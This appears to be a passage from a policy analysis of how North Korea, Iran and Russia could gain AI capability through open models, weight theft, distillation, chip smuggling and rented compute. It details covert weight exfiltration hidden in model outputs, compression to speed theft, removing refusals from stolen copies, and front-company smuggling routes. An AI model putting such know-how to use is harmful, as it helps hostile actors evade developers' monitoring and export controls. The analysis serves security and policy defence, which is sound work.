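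Epoch AI's report of 29 October shows that some attacks depend little on having the newest model. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The Chrome test that Kimi K3 failed in July also gave models the fix for each flaw. The browsers and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but by October an open model could do something close to what none had managed in July.

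How much the lag matters therefore depends on what the state wants to do. It hardly matters for phishing, translation, sorting documents or attacking organisations that are slow to install updates. A state that wants to break into well-defended networks, whose owners already use the newest closed models, would lose a lot by waiting six months, so it has the strongest reason to steal a model or gain hidden access to one.

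## Stealing or copying a closed model

Stealing a closed model's weights gives a state an exact copy, but it requires a serious intelligence operation against one of a few companies. Distillation, which mainly requires many accounts, produces only an imitation.

### What stolen weights are worth

The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic noticed people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned their accounts and reported them. A thief who runs a stolen copy on private hardware escapes this monitoring and can train away the model's refusals.

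But open-weight models give a state the same freedom, so theft adds only the closed model's lead of about six months. The stolen copy also gets no updates from the developer, whose customers move on to the model's successor.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things a thief would need to use stolen weights: the model's architecture, which might be possible to infer from the weights, and compute, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for a model like GPT-4. That price assumes the buyer can get GPUs on the open market. By the formula used earlier for GLM-5.2, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters compressed to 4 bits each needs about 1,080 GB of GPU memory, or two eight-GPU H100 servers. At 8 bits each, it needs four servers.

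### Who could steal a model

Most discussions of weight theft now use a threat model that originated in RAND's report. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The researchers identified 38 attack methods, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND report, uses the same classes.

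| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited expertise, several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | one capable person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, several months | up to $1 million | well-known criminal groups, industrial spies; also disgruntled employees |
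| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | up to $10 million | leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | up to $1 billion | the few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Five security levels match the attacker classes. A company at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attacker but not an OC4 one. To reach SL3, a company restricts who can touch the weights and makes those people work through software that prevents copying. SL4 adds hardware limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At SL5, weights that are not in use for customers sit on a network with no outside connection. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. Some of its experts thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

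RAND defines the classes by resources, not country, so placing the three states takes some inference. North Korea fits OC4. RAND cites an allegation, from a defector quoted in 2015, that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. If that is a yearly figure and roughly right, a $10 million operation would take 1 to 3 percent of the annual budget and a $1 billion one would exceed it. Russia also belongs in at least OC4 and is the only one of the three that might manage an OC5 operation, given the size and experience of its intelligence services. Iran is harder to place, but between OC3 and OC4 seems a cautious guess. These operation budgets may overstate the expense because, as RAND points out, states build hacking tools once and use them against many targets.

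Even North Korea, then, could plausibly steal a model from a company that had only reached SL3. It is unclear from outside how well the companies now protect themselves. OpenAI staff complained that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, one person told the newspaper. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that the programme is working. Most of these complaints concern code and research, and weights may have had better protection.

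The arrested engineer was in contact with a Saudi royal, not with any of the three sanctioned states, but the case shows why RAND's experts worried about insiders. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, is "90% sure" that Chinese spies are already inside the two companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He offers no evidence in that account. His complaint that the companies vet new staff much less than defence contractors do is easier to check. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes that future data centres for running models be purpose-built to SL5, the highest level of protection, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction at key points.

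A spy could also steal training methods instead of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider methods harder to protect, because a researcher can pass on an important idea in a short conversation. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Methods are therefore very valuable to a country with large data centres, but they would help a sanctioned state much less. Even if a stolen method halved the compute needed for training at Grok 4's scale, the state would still need 175 million GPU-hours.

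### Getting the file out

After breaking in, a thief still has to copy the weights out, and they are very large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry that in about 44 hours. But a server that sends people short answers does not normally send out terabytes, so the developer can cap its output or watch for unusual traffic.

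Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, work out how long a theft would take under such a cap. Their attacker has already broken into the server and smuggles the weights out inside the model's ordinary responses to accounts that the attacker controls. In simplified form, the time needed is

days = M / (k × B),

where M is the size of the weights, k is how many times smaller the attacker can make them, and B is the amount of hidden data that can leave each day. If the developer has a probability p of noticing on any given day, the chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p) raised to the number of days.

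They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3,600 GB, and an attacker with 200,000 accounts, each receiving as much output as an average user. A tenth of that output can carry hidden data. The table applies the formula to three of the services they consider.

| What the service sends its users | Hidden data per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
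| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 6 days | 4 hours |

Brown and colleagues set p, the developer's chance of noticing the theft each day, at 0.1 percent. For the text-only service, compression then raises the chance of success from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. That result depends heavily on the guess for p. If p were 1 percent, the compressed theft would succeed only 15 percent of the time. The model also keeps p constant however much data the attacker moves, which favors an attacker who moves it quickly.

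Even the successful text-only theft would be of little use, because it takes 188 days, and by then an open-weight model as good as the stolen one would probably be available to download. Theft through the model's output makes sense only where the service sends out much more than text. As a defence, Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and voice, so that little besides text leaves the servers that hold the weights.

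A thief may be able to compress a model further than ordinary compression allows, because the copy doesn't have to run well immediately. The thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this idea by replacing small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of patterns, so they had to store little more than each match's position in the list. They then trained the damaged model to recover what it had lost.

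The tests support a more modest claim than the abstract's 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The best result is for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Compressed about 14-fold, to 1.15 bits per parameter, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, down from 56.5 before compression. Guessing would score about 25. At 28-fold compression the model scored 48.4. A model with 7 billion parameters dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 at roughly 11-fold compression, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison does not show that larger models suffer more.

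The evidence for much higher compression comes from Llama 3 70B, whose weights Brown and colleagues shrank 160-fold while keeping the values close to the originals. They suggest that large models may compress especially well, but they did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. Until somebody does, 14-fold compression is a safer assumption than 32-fold, and at 14-fold the text-only theft would take more than 400 days.

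Repairing the model also takes hardware. At 14 GB of memory per billion parameters, the ratio from Rahman's model, retraining all 1.8 trillion parameters would need about 315 H100s. Training on a billion tokens, the amount used for the smallest model, would take at most 7,600 GPU-hours, or about a day on that many chips, but the chips would have to work together in one place. Restoring the model would take far more hardware than running it, so heavy compression suits China much better than North Korea or Iran.

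Brown and colleagues also tried three ways to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They also tried constantly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. This was more promising, but an attacker could undo at least part of the rearrangement. They preferred a hidden watermark, which records where and when a copy was made and takes a fraction of a second to add. It survived a small amount of further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark would help a company trace a leak or sue a competitor, but it would do little against a government that runs the model in secret and ignores foreign courts.

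An insider can avoid the bandwidth problem by copying the 3,600 GB onto an ordinary portable drive, a case Brown and colleagues exclude from their model. For a sanctioned state, recruiting or planting one employee with the right access may be more realistic than hiding data in the traffic of 200,000 accounts.

### Known thefts and undetected ones

*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper from the start of October 2026, says that few cases of stolen weights are known. On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to reach their weights, and for details of their defences. His request suggests that Congress does not have a fuller list of attempts than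 the public record.

RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in January 2024. Both leaks became known because the files circulated publicly, but an intelligence service would keep its copy secret.

There are good reasons to expect undetected thefts. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that finds a theft also has commercial reasons to stay quiet.

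The lack of public reports of theft is some evidence against frequent theft, if thefts are reasonably likely to become public, but almost no evidence against one or two successes. Suppose each theft has a one-in-four chance of becoming public. Three thefts would all stay secret 42 percent of the time, but ten would all stay secret only 6 percent of the time. If the chance were one in twenty, ten thefts would all stay secret 60 percent of the time. The availability of open weights is a better reason to think that the three sanctioned states rarely steal models.

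News reports can make theft look more common than it is by treating unauthorised use of a model as possession of it. The people who used Claude Mythos without authorisation in April 2026 gained access to the model, which is different from holding its weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes criminals who look for poorly protected AI services and use them to plan break-ins while the owner pays for the computing. Stolen access comes with the owner's servers, so a state that is short of chips may get more from a few weeks of access than from stolen weights. Intruders can get both if they find model files on a cluster they have hijacked.

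### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a closed model's answers, which doesn't require breaking in or smuggling out a huge file. The copier can start from an open-weight model and teach it only what the closed model does better. Brown and colleagues note that copies made this way usually perform significantly worse than the original.

The accusations so far concern Chinese companies. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cyber-defence agency) warned that six China-based firms had copied abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026; Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

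Anthropic gave more detail on 10 September, when it accused seven China-based laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The largest campaign, which Anthropic linked to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts made nearly three million exchanges a day, or at most about 860 per account. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its replies as training data. That would be harder to spot, because the questions come from real users.

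Anthropic can count exchanges reliably from its own records, but linking the accounts to a particular company takes judgement, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. The American agencies' warning makes the general charge more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the same developers. The figures are one side's account, since the Reuters report includes no reply from Alibaba, the other accused companies or the Chinese government. The Chinese embassy in Washington also gave Alper no immediate comment on Khanna's letters.

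None of the agencies' six firms or Anthropic's seven laboratories is North Korean, Iranian or Russian. Anthropic's report does accuse a group whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russia-based hacking group, of using Claude to attack others, but not of copying it. The group allegedly used AI at nearly every stage of operations against Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. It also built a system that rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it.

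If one of the three states ran its own distillation campaign, the training would be affordable. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of useful text, they would total 151 billion tokens. By the earlier formula, training a 70-billion-parameter model on all of it would take about 45,000 GPU-hours, or a month on 64 H100s. Training on a hundredth of the data would take only 450 GPU-hours and might be enough to improve one narrow skill. The cost may also fall. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have made copying cheaper.

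Getting the answers would be the harder part for a sanctioned state. Its agents would have to open and keep hundreds or thousands of accounts under false identities, and every ban would interrupt the collection. A small campaign would attract less attention than Alibaba's alleged one, but a state that can keep even a few accounts open might do better to use them directly for phishing or coding.

A sanctioned state also has the simpler option of downloading the open-weight models that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish. If Anthropic's accusations are right, those models already contain some of what the two companies copied from Claude.

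## Buying smuggled chips through front companies

The most direct way to get chips for a downloaded or stolen model is to buy servers in another company's name. If the purchase succeeds, the state owns the hardware and can keep it in one place, where the chips can work together to train a model as well as run one. US court cases describe the trade in detail, although nearly all of them concern China and many of the charges are still unproven.

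### How the chips change hands

Prosecutors describe much the same chain in each case. A manufacturer sells servers to a company in a third country, in what looks like a lawful sale. That company, the pass-through firm, claims it will use the servers itself but then hands them to brokers and shippers, who send them to the real customer.

Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the indicted owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, of sending China more than $300 million of hardware while telling manufacturers that the users were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One purchase order, for 27 servers with H100 chips, came to about $7.6 million. A packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the servers' destination, but an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official that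 all 27 had gone to China. Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026, and the charges have not been tested in court.

Exporters then needed no licence to send such servers to Malaysia or Singapore. The November rule requires one for most shipments of advanced chips to both countries, which makes the easiest step in the chain harder. Smugglers may move to other transit countries. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) lists the ten most likely ones, and the rule's special licence requirement covers four of them.

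Grunewald and Aird also distinguished two kinds of front company. A shell company has no real business and places small orders with distributors. A cloud company can serve real customers, buy chips in bulk from manufacturers and divert some of them. This second route takes more effort, because manufacturers vet bulk buyers more strictly and someone has to build a working business first. A state might make that effort to get thousands of chips, but would have no reason to do so for two servers.

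The final buyer can also be small. C4ADS, an American research group, studied purchasing contracts and found in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales, and the chips were often a small part of a much larger order. A sanctioned state's agent who bought from such a reseller would add another intermediary, making the American manufacturer even less likely to learn where the chips ended up.

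### Three prosecutions

The largest case involves servers widely believed to come from Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer that the indictment does not name. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. They and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun, then allegedly arranged for the servers to go to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. That was 5% of Supermicro's revenue in those years, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

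The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the amount smuggled is the value of everything the pass-through company bought. The only value the indictment gives for deliveries to China is at least $510 million, for late April to mid-May 2025. It also alleges, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that most of the servers the company ordered ended up in China. Epoch AI takes this to mean at least half, so it assumes in its model that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth went to China.

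Sun pleaded guilty on 9 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while Chang remained a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw did. Supermicro denies knowing about the operation, and Alibaba, which Tom's Hardware names as the customer, denies receiving the hardware.

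A Florida case is closer in size to what a sanctioned state might attempt. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Tampa company, Janford Realtor, that despite its name never took part in a property deal. Its two owners and two other defendants allegedly exported 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Those chips could supply the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 GPU-hours a year, roughly sixteen times what job A requires. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

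Press accounts do not always make clear which shipments arrived. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, counts the 50 H200s as delivered, but the Justice Department says the shipment failed and wants a court to confiscate the chips. The Justice Department is more likely to be right, since it would be unlikely to seek confiscation of chips that are already in China. The charges against all four defendants remain allegations.

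The third scheme delivered no servers. According to the criminal complaint, three men tried in October 2023 to buy 750 servers, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China, for $170 million. They allegedly named Thai companies as the buyers. Gerut reports that one company's compliance checks stopped the purchase and that a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal investigators, according to The Daily Signal's account of the complaint. Authorities arrested one of the men in March 2026, and the other two surrendered. As of May, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

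Supermicro helped to expose three outsiders, but if the larger indictment is right, its checks failed to stop its own co-founder over two years of orders. A North Korean or Iranian buyer is unlikely to have a senior executive on its side, so an attempt to buy hundreds of servers directly from a manufacturer would probably fail, as the $170 million order did.

### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate combines two models, one of chips diverted from legitimate suppliers and one of chips resold in China.

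The diversion model starts with the cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this to allow for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived. It then scales the result up to include smuggling that nobody has discovered. In simplified form,

total smuggled = A / d,

where A is the part of the alleged smuggling that really happened and d is the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. The model's median result is 530,000. With d at about 25 percent, that implies an A of roughly 130,000. If d were 10 percent, the same evidence would give 1.3 million, and if it were 80 percent, only about 160,000. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured.

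Epoch AI also gives a different upper limit for d, 60 percent. The total would then be about 220,000, so the discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate.

Another weakness is that almost 90 percent of the alleged total comes from two cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000). Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In the model, the number of the missing 50,000 that went to China ranges from none to all. The US government announced a criminal investigation of Megaspeed in November 2026, but Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement contained no charges. The evidence is better for some small cases. Epoch AI bases its figure of 1,776 H100s for a company called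 Hao Global on the plea agreement of a Texas man named Hsu, which CyberScoop describes.

The resale model multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Sales per dealer could vary almost sixtyfold, so the estimate is very uncertain. The median estimate for both years together is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

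Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the diversion model. This makes the final range narrower than either model's own, which would be reasonable if the two models' errors were unrelated. But both models draw on some of the same news investigations, and Epoch AI thinks some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the published range is probably too narrow.

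The main earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The table gives both estimates for 2024, with CNAS's figures as Epoch AI reports them.

| Smuggled to China in 2024 | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, median | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 90% range | 17,000–772,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
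| H100-equivalents, median | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 90% range | 13,000–599,000 | 64,000–419,000 |

The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s or H200s and fewer were A100s. The estimates roughly agree on the number of chips, but this is weak evidence that the number is right, because Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. As a separate check, CNAS found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls those data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers have a reason to exaggerate what they can supply.

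Earlier forecasts were much lower. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird estimated that a determined effort could get 5,500 advanced chips into China in 2025, with a range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000, above the top of that range. Two careful researchers underestimated the trade with China by this much, so analysts have reason not to rule out Iran or North Korea obtaining a few hundred chips.

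Training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a year would take 780 H100s, about 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of this traffic. The smallest case in Epoch AI's tables involved a college student who handled six A100s, two fewer chips than the server in job A contains.

### What a smuggled chip costs

Epoch AI lists original and resale prices for two large orders, and only a resale price for a third. The per-chip prices below are each order's price divided by its number of chips, and they include the cost of the servers.

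| Seller | H100-class chips | Original price per chip | Resale price per chip | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | $25,000 | $51,500 | 106% |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | $37,500 | $47,900 | 28% |
| "William" | 2,400 | not given | $50,000 | not known |

The resale prices are similar, but the markups vary widely because the original prices differ. The $25,000 figure may be an assumption, since Epoch AI's numbers imply exactly that price in two other cases. In the Lui case, the 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. A resale price of $50,000 would then be a markup of about 42 percent. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price.

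A reasonable working figure for an H100 is $50,000, with a markup of roughly 30 to 100 percent. The three orders come from press investigations published in 2024, and the H100 may have become cheaper as newer chips replaced it, but the three sanctioned states would probably pay more than Chinese buyers do. Grey-market prices inside Iran would be a closer guide to what Iran, at least, would pay.

Much of the markup is probably profit. Grunewald and Aird estimated that if smugglers only broke even, buying through shell companies would reduce computing power per dollar by 20 percent, equivalent to paying 25 percent more per chip. Buying through a cloud company would reduce it by only 3 percent. Both estimates have very wide ranges (0.4 to 96 percent for shell companies). A state that ran its own front could avoid paying a dealer's profit, but it would have to spread the setup cost over far fewer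 chips.

The buyer also has to power, cool and repair the servers. An H100 draws about 1.26 kilowatts, the figure used earlier, so running one for an hour takes about 13 cents of electricity at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if poor cooling doubled that bill, the hardware would still cost far more.

Repair costs are harder to estimate. Without Nvidia's support, a buyer needs spare parts and people who can diagnose faults. One broken component can disable a whole server, and a state with only one would then have no working server. An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and Chinese customers' continued large orders cast doubt on the claim. It is more convincing for a cluster of thousands of chips than for a single server, which a competent technician with spare parts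 could keep running.

The cost per delivered GPU-hour, including these expenses, is

(P × (1 + s) / H + e) / u,

where P is the price of a chip that arrives, s is the share of extra hardware bought as spares, H is the number of hours the chip stays in service, e is the hourly cost of electricity and u is the fraction of hours spent on useful work. The table assumes 10 percent spares, electricity at 13 cents an hour and useful work 80 percent of the time. These are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from a smuggled cluster.

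| Price per H100 that arrives | In service for three years | In service for five years |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2.80 per GPU-hour | $1.70 per GPU-hour |
| $100,000 | $5.40 per GPU-hour | $3.30 per GPU-hour |

The higher price could result from a broker charging a sanctioned state double, or from lost shipments. If a state pays in advance and only half its orders arrive, as happened with the four shipments in the Florida case, it effectively pays twice as much for each chip it receives.

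A state that buys chips also pays for the hours they sit idle. An agency that kept its server busy only a quarter of the time would pay about $8.90 for each useful hour, even if it bought at the lower price and spread the cost over three years. Unlike an owner, who has already spent the money, a front that secretly rented chips abroad could stop paying when the work ran out.

At $50,000 per chip, the two eight-GPU H100 servers needed for the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 cost $800,000. The chips for a training run like V4-Pro's would cost about $39 million, and those for job C would cost $2 billion, not counting the building and its 50-megawatt power supply. All three governments could afford the two servers, and probably the chips for the V4-Pro-scale run if it had a high priority. For job C, a state would need half as many chips as the Supermicro scheme allegedly bought over two years, and would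 then have to hide them in one place.

### How schemes come to light

The best chance to stop a smuggler is before the servers ship, when the supplier can still refuse the order. Suppliers scrutinize large orders most. In the case of the broker known as William, the $120 million purchase was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. Suppliers have much less reason to look closely at a company that orders one or two servers.

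An inspector can check whether shipped servers are where the buyer said they would be, but by then they may have moved. Most of the $510 million in deliveries specified in the Supermicro indictment took place in May 2025 or just before. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's audit of the pass-through company in August. They allegedly reused some of the replicas when a Commerce Department officer inspected the company in December. The charges became public in March 2026, about ten months after those deliveries.

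Other investigations have taken longer. The authorities made arrests over the $170 million order more than two years after the deal collapsed. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the criminal investigation became public only in November 2026. A defence lawyer told Gerut that most such cases take years to develop.

Limited funding for enforcement is one reason. CNAS calculates that the profits from three reported smuggling deals, about $140 million, were more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, puts federal spending on enforcement at $122 million in 2025. The two budget figures evidently cover different things, but both are much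 smaller than a single $2.5 billion smuggling case.

Enforcement is growing. By November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, and the administration has requested funding to double its export-control staff. CNAS has proposed software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. Inspectors could then learn that a chip was missing without visiting a warehouse, but they would still have to recover it.

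A buyer can learn little from the 25 percent detection rate about the chance of losing an order, because Epoch AI excluded known failed attempts from its database. Its figures therefore do not measure the share of orders that suppliers or customs officers stop. A sanctioned state would want to know that share more than any other number, but nobody has published a good estimate of it.

If the smuggling is discovered after delivery, the state loses its supplier but keeps its chips, which are then at greater risk from breakdowns than from arrests. In the Florida case, the Justice Department is asking the court for the 50 H200s it intercepted. In its announcement, the department mentions no plan to recover the 400 A100s that had already reached China, and American prosecutors would be no more likely to recover a server from Pyongyang or Tehran.

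Smuggling is therefore much more reliable for a state that needs one delivery than for one that needs many. If, for illustration, each order has a one-in-four chance of failing and exposing the front company, a state that wants two servers can place one order and have a 75 percent chance of getting them. A state that wants a hundred servers in ten equal batches would receive all of them through the same front only about 6 percent of the time. It could order all hundred at once, but an order that large tends to prompt an inspection.

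## Renting computing power or model access through intermediaries

A state that rents computing power has no hardware to move, but somebody else controls the machines and can switch them off.

A customer who rents GPU time logs in to a remote server and decides what to run on it, so a sanctioned state could install GLM-5.2 there. The operator would see who paid, how heavily the chips were used and how much data went in and out, but would not normally read the prompts. A customer with an account on a hosted model only sends text to the model, which the developer runs. The developer's systems have to process every request in readable form, so its staff can check what a customer is doing.

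A sanctioned state needs an intermediary to rent either computing power or model access. This could be a front company that signs the contract, a reseller that buys computing time in bulk and sublets it, or a person abroad who opens an account for someone else.

### What the law forbids

Before the November rule, export law did not restrict most renting. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips unless they were on a sanctions list or used the chips for a forbidden purpose.

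The November rule requires a licence above its threshold, but its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote use. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and the bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS issued its rule without waiting for the bill, so a data centre could argue in court that BIS lacks the authority to enforce parts of the rule.

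BIS also now says that some earlier renting was illegal. It interprets a 2023 rule as already requiring exporters to get a licence if a company from a restricted country was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past deals as contestable.

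Sanctions law is much stricter for the three states. American companies may not provide services to Iran or North Korea, with narrow exceptions such as some personal communications tools for Iranians. The rules for Russia are less sweeping. American companies may not deal with anyone on the Treasury's blocking list, and since September 2024 they have also been barred from supplying Russia with certain IT services, including cloud services for business-management and engineering software. The law is therefore less clear for an ordinary Russian company that wants to rent a few GPUs than for an Iranian one. A foreign-owned data centre may fall outside some of these prohibitions, but the Treasury can add the data centre to the list.

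Ignorance is also a stronger defence under the export rule than under sanctions law. The new data-centre control applies to exporters who have "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which includes awareness that it is highly probable. The Treasury can fine an American company for serving a sanctioned customer even if it did not know who the customer was. A convincing front company may therefore protect a foreign data centre's chip supplier from liability under the export rule, but it does not fully protect an American cloud provider from a sanctions penalty.

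American data centres are a gap in the export rule. The National Law Review article explains that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule's text does not cover customers who rent them from abroad. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a separate rule to address this. It would require American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the proposal by mid-2025. Without that rule, how carefully an American provider checks foreign customers depends largely on its own policies and its fear of sanctions penalties.

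### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

The best-documented case of large-scale renting involves INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that it had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Indonesia, according to The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025).

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises the chain of sales. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker based in California. Aivres sold 32 racks, each with 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found it a customer, the Chinese startup INF Tech, and INF Tech had signed. The racks were running at a site in Jakarta by October 2025.

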